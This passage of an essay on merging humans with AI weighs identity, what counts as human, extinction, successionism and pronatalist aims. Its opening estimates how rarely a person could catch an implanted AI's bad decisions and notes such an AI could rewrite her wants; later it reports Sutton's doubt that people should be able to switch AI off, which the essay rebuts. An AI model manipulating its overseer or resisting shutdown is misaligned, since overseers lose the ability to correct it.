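Even then, she could supervise only a little of what it did. Suppose it makes 100,000 decisions in the time she needs to check 100 of them, chosen at random. If 1% of its decisions go against her wishes, she has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of those. If it makes a single disastrous decision, her chance of catching it is 0.1%. Both figures assume that she would recognise a bad decision.

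Watching for disagreements also fails if the AI part can write to her brain and change what she wants. One check would be to disconnect the AI part for a while and ask whether she still endorses what they had been doing together. That check gets harder as she relies more on the AI part for memory and reasoning, because the woman answering would be much less capable than the mind that made the plans.

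Suppose her brain dies after thirty years, and the AI part holds nearly everything she learned in that time. On the psychological account, she might live on in it, provided it was conscious and held enough of her earlier memories and character. On the organism and brain accounts, she is dead. People who only meant to add a device could end up uploaded this way without choosing to be.

### One mind or two?

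*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best philosophical case for calling the combination one mind. It argues that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count when part of it happens outside. In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. If an implant did the turning, most people would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

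Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Inga, who has a normal memory, simply remembers it. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does the same work for him as memory does for her. They list four features that make this a clear case:

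1. Otto always has the notebook and rarely acts without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He trusts it automatically when he finds it.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

An AI part wired into the brain could easily do better than a notebook on the first two. Clark and Chalmers also say that Otto himself, not just his memory, extends into the notebook. By this reasoning, the woman has grown rather than become a small part of something else, and the AI part is as much hers as her memory is.

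But besides storing information, an AI part would reach conclusions she had never considered, so it would often lack the fourth feature, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether that one is essential. The third feature, automatic trust, conflicts with control. The more she checks the AI part, the less it resembles Otto's notebook and the less it qualifies as part of her mind. Someone who wanted to merge in order to stay in charge would therefore have to give up much of the checking to count as merged.

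The argument also applies better to beliefs than to experiences, since Clark and Chalmers accept that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the head. If the AI part had experiences that she couldn't feel, there would be two streams of consciousness, however closely the two parts worked together.

A notebook also has no goals, whereas the AI does. Clark and Chalmers allow that one member of a very interdependent couple might store the other's beliefs, but the couple are still two people who can want different things and divorce. Sharing a memory is therefore not enough to make the woman and the AI one person. With a thousand times her capacity, the AI part might even use her brain as a notebook, looking up her preferences when it needed them.

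Which description is right matters legally and morally. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If the AI part belongs to the woman's mind, a company that rewrites its software without asking her is doing something close to operating on her brain without consent. If it is a separate agent, the company is changing the partner that does nearly all of her thinking, and she may have no more say than any other customer.

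## Whether the result is still human

A person might survive merger without remaining human. If the psychological account of identity is right, someone who uploads could live on as software, without a body or a species. Humanity can also outlast its current members. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in 120 years, but humanity will continue if people keep having children. So the case for merger holds only if the people who merge survive and whatever they become counts as the humanity that merger's supporters wanted to keep.

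### Four criteria and five cases

People who ask whether a being is human may have any of four criteria in mind:

1. Species. The being is a living organism that belongs to *Homo sapiens*. Biologists commonly define a species as a group of populations whose members can interbreed and have fertile offspring. An infertile person still belongs, because the definition applies to populations.
2. Descent. The being comes from human parents through biological reproduction. A looser version also accepts beings that people make by copying themselves or by passing on what they know.
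3. Capacities and form of life. The being belongs to a kind whose members typically think, feel and act within the human range, and live a life with a body, a childhood, dependence on others, ageing and death. The word "typically" keeps newborns and people with severe disabilities in.
4. Culture and values. The being has taken over languages, practices and ideals from earlier humans and carries them on as its own.

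| Case | Species | Descent | Capacities and form of life | Culture and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with an implant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gene-edited child | Yes, unless the edits prevent interbreeding | Yes | Disputed for very large gains | Yes |
| Person whose brain is mostly artificial | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if the person's own values still direct the whole |
| Upload | No | Only in the looser version | Disputed | Yes, at least at first |
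| AI trained on human writing | No | Disputed even in the looser version | No | Disputed |

The first row describes implants like today's, which leave the brain to do its own thinking.

Some people fear that gene editing will produce a separate species. The bioethicist George Annas and two colleagues proposed treating inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity, arguing that a new species might enslave or slaughter the old one, or that the old one might attack first. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that a continuum of differently modified people, overlapping with unmodified ones, is much more likely. Existing genetic variation supports this view. Two unrelated people already differ at several million places in their DNA, so a child with 10,000 edits would differ from an unedited sibling by far less than strangers differ from each other. If every edit used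 a version that other people already carry, there would be little reason to expect problems with interbreeding. An extra chromosome might cause problems, since mismatched chromosomes often reduce fertility.

A large rise in ability could take an edited child outside the human range without making her a new species. A gain of 60 IQ points wouldn't take most children outside that range, because some people already think at that level. Nobody knows what a gain of several hundred points would mean.

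Someone with a mostly artificial brain may still have a human body that eats, ages and has children, so an animalist can regard the new brain as a replacement organ. But many legal systems count a person as dead once the whole brain has permanently stopped working, even if machines keep the heart beating, so the brain is an unusual organ to replace. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that really merging with AI would mean rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense it was still the person's brain.

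A faithful upload would take far more from one human than a child does, because it would have all of that person's memories and character, while a child gets half of each parent's genes and none of their memories. But copying isn't reproduction, so an upload meets only the looser version of the descent criterion.

Whether an upload keeps a human form of life depends on how it lives. One that ran at normal speed in a simulated town, with a virtual body and no copies, would keep much of it. An upload in Hanson's economy, copied a thousand times and working a thousand times faster than a brain, would keep much less. The Nation predicts that uploads would share so many memories and traits that they would merge into a single hive mind. They could, but the same technology would also let them keep their minds separate.

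Whether the result counts as human depends on how someone combines the four criteria. Someone who requires all four will count people with today's implants or modest gene editing as human, but not uploads. If meeting any one criterion is enough, uploads count as human, but some chatbots may have to count too.

### Mind children

Many people who would count an upload as human say that the pattern of thought matters and the material doesn't. Language models also get their patterns from humans, so it is hard to count uploads as human on this basis without also counting AI.

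In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and was content for them to take over. Humans inherit culture as well as genes, and he expected machines to take on the cultural inheritance and develop it further without DNA. Hanson has also called AIs "mind children". He argues that the values of biological descendants will drift from today's too, just as people today have drifted from the values of their ancestors, so unfamiliar values are a poor reason to disown artificial descendants. The commentator roon goes further, remarking that language models are in effect uploads.

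As an argument, the idea has three steps:

1. An upload counts as human because it carries human patterns of thought, whatever it runs on.
2. A language model trained on human writing also carries human patterns of thought.
3. So the language model counts as human too, at least to some extent.

One reply is that an upload, unlike a language model, continues a particular person's life. It might remember that person's wedding, for example, and intend to keep a promise they made. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people but doesn't continue any of their lives. Continuing a life can't be the only way to count as human, though, because a newborn baby doesn't do that either. The baby is human because it has human parents, which a language model also lacks.

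Supporters of mind children can ask why only those two links should count. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argues that if "child" is a strictly biological term, an adopted child can never be one. The same reader asks whether a famous author might feel more affection for people whose lives the books had changed than for a hostile son or daughter. These examples show that people can love, and feel like parents to, someone they didn't conceive, but not that love or teaching makes anything human. An adopted child was already human before the adoption, and a chimpanzee raised by an equally devoted family would still be a chimpanzee.

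Text also preserves very little of any one writer. A person who wrote a million words, or about ten books, would leave roughly six million characters, which hold less than a megabyte of information at about one bit per character. The memory estimates of Zanichelli and colleagues imply that a simplified model of a human brain would need at least 1.3 million gigabytes, more than a billion times as much. This comparison exaggerates the loss, since much of any brain model would be the same for everyone. Still, a language model may well contain much less about any individual than an upload of that person would, though more about humanity in general.

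An upload would copy one person by emulating their brain, while a language model may predict what people write by a process quite unlike the one in a writer's head. The process matters as well as the output, because a very good impressionist does not become partly the person he impersonates.

These differences might shrink over time. An upload stripped down for work could end up with a human past but few human concerns. AI could become either less human or more so. Developers also train language models on whether their programs run or their proofs are valid, which may take the models further from the human patterns they started with. But somebody could build an AI with a body, a long childhood and lasting friendships. The upload could then claim to be more human than that AI only because of its history.

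Mind children have their strongest claim to being human under the culture criterion. Continuing a culture involves using it, arguing about it and changing it, not just storing it as a library does. AI systems already write, teach and argue. It is much less clear whether they hold any ideals as their own. A language model can write well about grief without having lost anyone, and if it isn't conscious, nothing it describes matters to it.

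Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher at the University of Alberta, uses the comparison with children to question whether people should be able to turn AI off. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal essay, reports that he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AI deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

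Parents don't want such a button partly because a child grows up among billions of other people who can resist if the child turns out badly. If a child could kill everyone, most parents would want a way to stop the child. People can object to everyone's death without thinking DNA is sacred.

### How a species can end

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies human extinction, thinks arguments about successors go wrong because people use "extinction" for different events. In an article for Salon (2023), Torres counted at least six types and defined three that matter here:

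- Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- Final extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction happens if there are successors, but they lack something that successors ought to have.

An asteroid that killed everyone would cause both terminal and final extinction. If everyone uploaded and no biological humans remained, the extinction would be terminal but not final. If unconscious machines replaced everyone, anyone who thinks successors should be conscious would also call it normative extinction.

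A species can also disappear by turning into another one, without any generation dying early. Biologists call this pseudoextinction. Gene editing might cause it in humans over many generations if it changed the whole population enough, but a single generation of edited children would not.

Under some definitions of humanity, replacement by AI would count as survival. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) quotes Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". On that definition, an AI that killed every person on Earth would not cause human extinction, because the AI would itself be humanity. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. By their definition, whether humanity had survived would depend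 on the AI's moral status and on whether it counted as a descendant.

Two people could therefore both say they oppose human extinction even if one wants to save the species and the other would be glad to see it replaced. *'Humanity'*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, also finds no clear agreement among philosophers on what the word means. Writers can define a technical term as they like, but readers told that a policy will prevent human extinction will probably assume that people are going to live.

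People also disagree about whether an extinction without suffering would be bad. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct, which is a process, from being extinct, which is the state afterwards. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On further-loss views, the world also loses something by having no humans in it.

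Merger would avoid some of these further losses more easily than others. If the loss is of happy future people, happy uploads might make up for it. If the loss is of the only beings able to act for moral reasons, successors who could do so would make up for it. But the philosopher Samuel Scheffler includes singing, dancing, intimate friendship and family celebrations in his list. Successors would have to carry on those practices, or something close to them, and a being could be conscious and moral without doing any of them.

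In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo disputes the idea that humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of future lives. If he is right, the only loss in replacing humans with equally happy beings would be any harm to the people replaced.

### Is merger a form of extinction?

In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres criticizes Altman's claim that humans and superhuman AI must form one team to avoid conflict. Torres argues that AI can't become a biological human, so humans would have to become digital. They would then be the same kind of being as the AI, and *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist. Torres concludes that Altman's plan for avoiding human extinction would itself cause it.

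This is a fair description of a world in which everyone uploads, but it is less certain as a reading of Altman, whose essay also counts electrodes and close friendship with a chatbot as forms of the merge. Torres says friendship with a chatbot isn't a true merge and infers that Altman means uploading, citing his 2016 remark that he would love it and his place on Nectome's waiting list. Both concern what Altman wants for himself, so they don't show that he plans uploading for everyone. On 1 May 2026, according to The Nation, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. He may have changed his mind, or only the way he presents his views in public.

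Torres objects to technology that would turn people into something else, but not to every link between people and machines. In The Nation, Torres points out that early humans used stone tools to scrape meat from bones, and that people now have pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes that relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. These improve human life without ending it. By this standard, the first two degrees of merger (using a chatbot and having an implant that reads intentions) are acceptable and uploading is not. A mostly artificial brain is harder to classify.

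Even universal access to uploading wouldn't end the species if enough people refused. Torres cites estimates that a population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to be genetically diverse enough to persist. If 8 billion people uploaded and a million didn't, *Homo sapiens* could survive indefinitely, provided the uploads left the others alone and left them somewhere to live. The charge of extinction therefore depends on what happens to those who refuse. Torres expects merged people and AI to enslave them, after which they die out, and attributes this prediction to Altman. But Altman's prediction in The New Yorker was slightly different. He said that humans and AI would enslave one another in a future without a merge.

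Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and writes that there would be nothing bad about the species disappearing because everyone freely chose not to have children. By the same reasoning, there should be nothing bad about it disappearing because everyone freely and safely uploaded. Torres therefore can't object to merger just because it would end the species. The objection has to rest on force, deaths, or billionaires shutting out everyone else, all of which Torres raises. If uploading kills the person, there would be mass premature death in a world where everyone uploaded in the mistaken belief that they would survive.

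People who value the human species for its own sake can make a stronger objection, because they would see even a painless merger that everyone agreed to as a loss.

### Posthuman dignity and its critics

Bostrom defends the opposite view, that becoming posthuman need not be a loss. He uses "dignity" to mean either moral status (the right to basic respect) or excellence of character. He thinks posthumans could have both, because dignity consists in what a being is and could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin".

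The bioethicist Leon Kass argued that trying to turn a man into more than a man might dehumanise him, much as turning him into a cockroach would. He predicted that people who gained full technical control of human nature would end up like contented cows, and pointed readers to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that nature's gifts include cancer and dementia, and that human nature includes a capacity for torture and genocide. He adds that the citizens in Huxley's novel are not posthuman, because their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds and left them less able than ordinary people.

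Bostrom also points out that modern people might look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. They read, fly around the world and live much longer, and nobody thinks they have lost their dignity as a result. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that any large change is degrading. But a hunter-gatherer's baby brought up in a modern city would learn to read and drive like anyone else, so the difference is in culture and tools. Uploading would change what a person is made of, how long they could live and how many copies of them could exist.

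The political theorist Francis Fukuyama worried instead that weaker people would lose their moral status once society stopped treating dignity as something all humans share and only humans have. Bostrom answers that societies have extended full moral status to women, people without property and people who aren't white without taking it from anyone else, and he sees no reason why they couldn't extend it again. In those cases, though, people with power extended rights to people with less. Unenhanced humans who granted posthumans full moral status might soon depend on those posthumans to preserve their own.

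The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but not the radical kind, which he defines in *Humanity's End* (2010) as improving important abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. He argues that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for one species and may not be for another, a view he calls species-relativism. Teaching a child to read might be an example. A parent can treasure the months of slow progress, while beings who copied skills from mind to mind in a second would see those months as wasted. Neither would be wrong about their own lives. Humans could therefore have good reason to stay human even if posthumans were glad to be posthuman.

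A critic could answer that a six-year-old doesn't see the point of most adult pleasures, yet has good reason to grow up. Agar can reply that adulthood belongs to the same human life as childhood, and that adults can still enjoy playing with children. The strength of that reply depends on how much of their old life posthumans could still appreciate. Agar and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because a posthuman could have full dignity and a human could still reasonably decline to become one. Agar's position also allows a good deal of genetic enhancement, such as a gain of 7 IQ points, which is clearly moderate. Becoming an upload that thinks a thousand times faster than a brain is clearly radical.

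The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel takes a harder line in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He treats it as a basic moral principle that the future's moral worth depends on whether people today would recognise it as human. By that principle, a hunter-gatherer who found modern life unrecognisable would have had to conclude that modern lives are worth nothing. The principle makes more sense as a warning that people can't judge whether a very strange future would be good, and so should be slow to bring one about.

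Alexander is more open to successors than Hoel or Agar, but only to certain kinds. He contrasts a future in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art that humans couldn't understand and remember their human forebears fondly with one in which a machine that isn't conscious kills everyone to make paperclips. He would want successors to be conscious, distinct individuals who care about things like art, science and philosophy. One of his readers objected that if the successors were happy overall, it shouldn't matter whether they made art. Others answered that they wanted more from life than feeling happy, including challenges and relationships with real people.

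None of Alexander's conditions requires successors to be human by descent or species. He also doubts that merging with AI will produce these successors. He notes that surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants that, because a tool is usually more useful when its owner can put it down. Pacemakers are an exception, but they replace a function the body has lost.

Alexander would still object to ideal successors if they replaced humans by force. He imagines a fleet of conscious, cultured and more advanced aliens coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He thinks even Larry Page would want humans to fight back, and he doesn't consider that prejudice. In his view, people have rights to life, liberty and property, and beings who would violate them on that scale are less admirable than they think they are. He would be most willing to accept replacement by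 AI that didn't use force.

A reader replied that people admire resistance partly because it deters later invaders, which wouldn't apply if AI replaced humans only once. But the right to defend one's life doesn't seem to depend on deterrence, since someone attacked by the last murderer on Earth would still be justified in fighting back.

### Transhumanism and successionism

In principle, transhumanism and successionism are far apart, since a transhumanist hopes to survive the change and a successionist would let AI replace humanity. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* says that successionist ideologies present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable, and suggests that they spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI risk. That may explain their appeal, but a comforting belief can be true, so the arguments for successionism still need to be answered.

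The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that humans should arrange their own extinction. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes his reasoning that resources are limited, that artificial creatures might one day get better lives out of them than humans could, and that it would then be kinder to have artificial children. This assumes that the creatures would be conscious. The same reasoning would also imply that if children in rich, peaceful countries have better lives on average than children elsewhere, people elsewhere should stop having children, which hardly anyone believes.

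The market researcher Daniel Faggella promotes the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an intelligence so capable and so valuable that people would gladly let it govern in their place. He held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025. Torres also cites Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who says he meets people in AI who think having human babies is unethical because it would attach the parents to the biological world. This view is the opposite of pronatalism, and it is unclear from Lanier's account how many people hold it.

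Torres calls both camps "pro-extinctionist", since both expect successors to supplant *Homo sapiens*. The label covers people who want very different things, including Yudkowsky, who wants AI development halted but once said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life.

The investor Peter Thiel is an example of how hard it can be to classify someone's views. In a 2025 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, then said he didn't know and that the question contained many others. When Douthat asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes. He also said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but about uploading he said, "I'd rather have my body."

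Thiel's hesitation is weak evidence that he wants humans replaced. An immortal, heavily altered Thiel would still be of human descent and might belong to the species, but he would no longer live a human form of life. The answer to Douthat's first question therefore depends on whether being human is judged by descent, species or form of life.

Transhumanism and successionism come closest on uploading. If an upload is the person who entered the scanner, a transhumanist who uploads has escaped human limits. If it is someone new, the transhumanist has died and left an artificial successor. A successionist would accept that outcome, but the transhumanist was trying to avoid it.

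## What pronatalists want to preserve

Pronatalists want more births for different reasons, so a technology that satisfies one pronatalist may do nothing for another. Most of their reasons fall under six aims. The table shows how far each route would serve each aim if the technology worked as its supporters hope.

| Aim | Implants | Genetic enhancement | Uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough workers and innovators | Yes, while AI works better with a human partner | A little, after about 20 years | Yes, with no births, until AI is cheaper |
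| More lives worth living | Adds no lives | Adds no lives, but might improve some | Yes, if uploads are conscious and live well |
| Family lines and genes | No effect | Yes | Continues the person but not the genes |
| Particular cultures or faiths | Only if people go on joining them | The same, and some faiths object | Keeps present members, and some faiths object |
| Birth and child-rearing as a way of life | Compatible, but may delay births | Compatible, but changes how children begin | No |
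| Continuation of the human species | Compatible | Yes, unless the edits are extreme | No |

### Workers, and Musk's case for more births

According to HOPE not hate, a British group that investigates the far right, Musk posted in 2022 that if births kept falling, "civilization will indeed die with a whimper in adult diapers". The worry here is that an ageing population would have too few young people to support the old. In his October 2026 post about Italy and Japan, he expressed a different worry, that whole countries and cultures would disappear.

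The sociologist James Hughes sets out the economic worry more carefully in an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He cites a projection in which the world's population peaks in the 2080s and falls below 10 billion by 2100, while the share of old people doubles or triples. He thinks the more slowly this happens, the better off people will be, but also that healthier old people could work longer and automation could make up for some of the missing workers.

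In a simplified population, ten more years of work would do more for the pension system than a return to replacement fertility. Suppose everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85, women have their children at 30 on average, and nobody migrates. At replacement fertility, there are 2.25 workers per retired person. At 1.14 children per woman, the ratio eventually falls to about 1.2. If better health let people work until 75, the ratio would be about 3.0 even at that lower fertility rate. But the population would keep shrinking, and each generation would have fewer inventors.

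Musk's own forecasts weaken this reason for having children. A child born in 2026 would start work in the mid-2040s, but he told the Oakland jury that AI might be smarter than any human by 2027. If he is right, employers may have little use for the extra workers by the time they grow up.

Neuralink is his answer to that problem. Fortune (2022) reported that he had said all humans would eventually need a brain–computer interface. According to Mint's *Would you get a brain chip implant?*, he planned to increase production of Neuralink's chips in 2026 to help people keep up with AI.

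If this worked and every Italian had an implant and a useful job alongside AI, each generation would still be about 54% of the size of the one before, at 1.14 children per woman. After three generations, Italians would number about 16% of what they do now. Symbiosis might help a culture indirectly, since people who had lost control of their country to machines could struggle to preserve their way of life at any birth rate. But it would not raise the low birth rates that Musk complains about.

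Mother Jones accuses AI moguls more generally of imagining that people will celebrate them for building an ark, when they opened the floodgates themselves. That criticizes their motives, but their plans might still work. The problem with Musk's plan is that it would save only people who have already been born.

Uploading could supply workers without any births, as in Hanson's upload economy. Someone who wanted children only as future workers would have no reason to object to a country of working uploads where no child had been born for a century.

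### More lives worth living

Another reason to want births is that a life worth living is good in itself, so more such lives make the world better, other things being equal. Hughes takes this argument from the longtermists, who give future lives the same weight as present ones. He doubts that anyone knows how to help people in the distant future, and reduces the weight of their interests to zero by 2100. He estimates that people can be six times as certain of the social benefit of a baby born in 2035 as of one born in 2080.

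Hughes also considers the person-affecting view, which holds that people have obligations only to those who already exist. On this view nobody has a duty to create new people, but births can still matter because they help the living, for instance by providing carers and taxpayers. He thinks any public case for births should start there.

His version of pronatalism is politically progressive. He rejects any restriction on reproductive freedom and thinks public policy should not favour one's own descendants over other people's. He wants governments to pay for child allowances, parental leave, childcare, healthcare, school lunches and higher education. He admits that financial incentives from Denmark to Japan have had only marginal effects on birth rates, but he believes no country has offered enough. Even so, he doesn't expect fertility to return to 2.1 children per woman this century.

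Implants and embryo selection add no lives. Parents who choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos still have one child, though possibly a healthier or cleverer one. Uploading could add a vast number of lives, which raises a familiar problem with adding up welfare. If 8 billion people each have a life worth 100 units of welfare, their total is 800 billion, while a trillion uploads with lives worth 1 unit each have a total of 1 trillion. If only the total matters, the second world is better, even though every life in it is barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion".

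The uploads in Hanson's economy might have much better lives than that, but employers would copy them for profit, which wouldn't ensure that the extra lives were good. A pronatalist with this aim would have to care about how uploads live as well as how many there are.

### The Collinses and which descendants count

Malcolm and Simone Collins, an American couple, want their family to continue and to change. In their Based Camp newsletter, they say their aim is the "intergenerational flourishing of our family". *A Pronatalist Vision of Humanity's Future*, a critical account from the Center for Genetics and Society, describes them and Musk as the most visible members of the new pronatalist movement.

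Malcolm and Simone have calculated that if their descendants have at least eight children each for eleven generations, the family will outnumber everyone now alive. The arithmetic is right, since 8 multiplied by itself eleven times is about 8.6 billion. But if every descendant had children with someone from outside the family, a member of the eleventh generation would inherit on average about 0.1% of their DNA from the couple, and some would inherit none. The couple's legacy would be mostly a line of descent and, if their descendants keep them, a set of customs.

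The couple already use genetic selection. UnHerd reported that all three children they had by November 2023 came from IVF, and that they selected some for traits such as IQ or happiness. HOPE not hate found that some people in the movement care less about the number of babies than about the genetic "quality" of the parents. Hughes's pronatalism is incompatible with that view because he wants to make parenthood affordable for everyone.

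The Collinses also care about intelligence because they expect AI to become uncontrollable if people become less intelligent, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Selecting embryos to prevent this would have the same limits as Benson-Tilsen's plan, with small gains and a wait of about two decades.

Malcolm Collins doubts Musk's preferred alternative. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Collins wrote that he began his career in brain–computer interfaces and left when he realised how stuck the field was. Tissue blurs the signal that reaches devices outside the skull, and he didn't think people would have surgery for a recreational device. He described progress as "nowhere close to AI timelines". He was writing about devices for healthy people, so the recent gains for paralysed patients don't prove him wrong.

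The descendants Malcolm Collins has in mind may not resemble people. The Collinses ask their children whether their descendants in a hundred thousand or a million years would seem closer to a man or to a god, and think the reasonable answer is a god. Philosophy for Life's *The Religion of the Future Police* describes how Malcolm got through hardship by imagining that such descendants, the "Future Police", were watching everything he did. He imagined them cheering when he acted for the long-term good of the species or the family.

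The Collinses seem to judge what counts as a descendant by its ancestry and achievements, without requiring it to live as people do now. A godlike AI might have the achievements but would lack the ancestry. An upload of a Collins great-grandchild is a harder case, because it would have a family history but no genes. They could accept it if they care mainly about passing on a tradition that improves with each generation, but not if they care about the bloodline.

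They also worry about the species as a whole. Malcolm has warned that humanity could disappear if nobody fixes the birth rate, and he hopes his descendants will determine the future of the species. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that the couple also predict a new human species. If they are right about both, having enough children would save humanity, but part of it would become a different species.

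Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares count technologically modified posthuman descendants as part of "humanity." In that sense, the Collinses' godlike heirs would continue humanity even if *Homo sapiens* died out.

### Religious objections to making people

Many religious people want large families but object to designing their children. The Catholic Church treats large families as a blessing but rejects IVF. Every form of embryo selection on sale requires IVF, so Catholics who follow the Church's teaching cannot use any of them.

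The reasoning behind this extends beyond laboratories. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a document by the Catholic Church's International Theological Commission that Pope Leo XIV approved for publication, argues that human dignity is a "free gift that precedes us", not something people construct or acquire. It criticises the dream of using technology to make an evolutionary leap, calling it almost a kind of "self-generation". It adds that the dream is individualistic, and that in practice markets and the pursuit of profit often harm the people it was supposed to help.

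If dignity is a gift, neither enhancement nor lack of ability can change it. This gives religious pronatalists an answer to the first premise of the argument for merger. A person whom every machine outperforms would still be relevant in the sense of having value regardless of ability, and would not need to merge to keep that value. The answer does not cover the other senses of relevance, because a believer with infinite dignity can still have no job or live under a government that ignores that dignity.

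The theologians also distinguish transhumanism from posthumanism, which people often confuse. In their account, transhumanism keeps humans at the centre and wants to make them more powerful, to the point of defeating death, which they call naive and arrogant. Posthumanism in the strict sense denies that there is a human form worth preserving and blurs the boundary with machines, which they see as a form of escape. They reject both, and conclude that no "substitution or suppression of the human" can resolve the tension between human limits and human longings. Uploading everyone would seem to fit that description.

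The theologians don't reject technology as such. They warn against accepting every human limitation and want to adopt whatever is good in scientific progress. A medical implant such as Arbaugh's seems easy to accept on these terms. Implants for healthy people who want to keep up with AI are a harder case. Medicine also alters what nature provides, so the theologians have to say at what point help becomes redesign.

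Someone can object to manufacturing people and still value the people made that way as much as anyone else. Catholic teaching holds that parents must accept a child born through IVF as a gift like any other. A consistent Catholic would presumably say the same of a gene-edited child. An upload is different because the Church teaches that a human person is body and soul together, and a running program has at most a simulated body.

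*Full Text of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical from May 2026, applies the Church's social teaching to AI, including on dignity, labour and the common good. An encyclical is a formal letter from the pope and carries more authority for Catholics than a commission's document.

The Collinses and the International Theological Commission both expect human beings to become more like God. The Collinses expect this to take a very long time and a lot of selective breeding. The Commission presents it as something that God gives through Christ and that people could never achieve themselves, so its theologians would see the Collinses' project as an attempt to produce it by human effort.

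Other religious traditions set different limits. Many Jewish authorities permit IVF, and Israel, which has unusually high fertility for a rich country, pays for it. But wherever the most fertile communities refuse enhancement, they may outgrow the people who accept it. Suppose 1% of a population averages 4.2 children per woman and the rest average 1.4. The small group doubles each generation while the rest shrink by a third, so the two would be equal in size after a little over four generations, or about 125 years, if the children kept their parents' faith. Enhancement would then have done little to preserve the cultures that grew. Superhuman AI may arrive long before this difference in fertility matters much.

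### Birth as a way of life

Some people value the arrival of children for more than the adults they become. The philosopher Hannah Arendt used the word "natality" for the fact that people enter the world as newcomers and can therefore start something new. In *Transhumanism and the Fate of Natality*, Cruz (2013) asked how much attention books on transhumanism give to natality.

The theologian and scholar of religion Eduardo Cruz collected 68 English-language books dealing with transhumanism and radical life extension, all published from 2002 onwards. He classed 34 as mostly critical, 23 as mostly in favour and 11 as mixed. The word "natality" appeared in 15, all of them critical. He also searched for words such as "birth", "womb", "procreation" and "future generations". Most of the books mentioned birth, but Cruz judged that the transhumanist ones gave it little importance beyond screening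 for defects and leaving people free not to have children.

A count of one word is limited evidence. "Natality" in this sense is Arendt's term, so its absence may show only that transhumanists don't read her. The sample also ends in 2012 and leaves out journal articles and blogs, where Cruz thought supporters of life extension were better represented. He called his conclusions tentative and acknowledged his own leaning towards natality.

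The passages he quotes are better evidence than the count. The biologist Stanley Shostak accepted that the pleasures of birth would become rare as "sterile immortals" filled the population, and that these immortals would lack some human traits. The philosopher Asher Seidel imagined a sexless, childless species of very intelligent beings with indefinitely long lives, and argued that their lives would be close to ideal. Both saw that their plans would mean few or no children, but neither thought this a decisive objection.

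Cruz defends birth partly on biological grounds. Human babies are born helpless, adults find their faces enchanting, and people everywhere tell stories to the young. He suggests that most people would refuse better eyes and bones if it meant losing the ability to tell children stories. But an evolved desire isn't automatically a good one, and in countries where women average 1.14 children, many people seem to live well without having children.

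His stronger argument, which comes from Arendt, is that a newborn has no past to defend, so each generation can look at the world afresh and change it. Supporters of long life answer that old people with healthy brains would stay creative. They might, but experience makes some ideas harder to give up, even for someone with a healthy brain.

Some transhumanists care about preserving childhood. One reply to Hughes's essay on IEET came from a father of five who had written articles for a transhumanist website about childhood becoming rare. He argued that people must preserve it by every means, and that the safest way was still to have children.

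Someone who values birth and child-rearing for their own sake can accept implants as long as parents go on having children. Genetic selection keeps pregnancy and upbringing but adds a choice at the start, and parents who paid for a high genetic score might find it harder to welcome the child they have. Uploading an adult offers nothing this person values, because it produces no newborn and the upload already has an adult's memories and opinions.

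### Waiting for the implant

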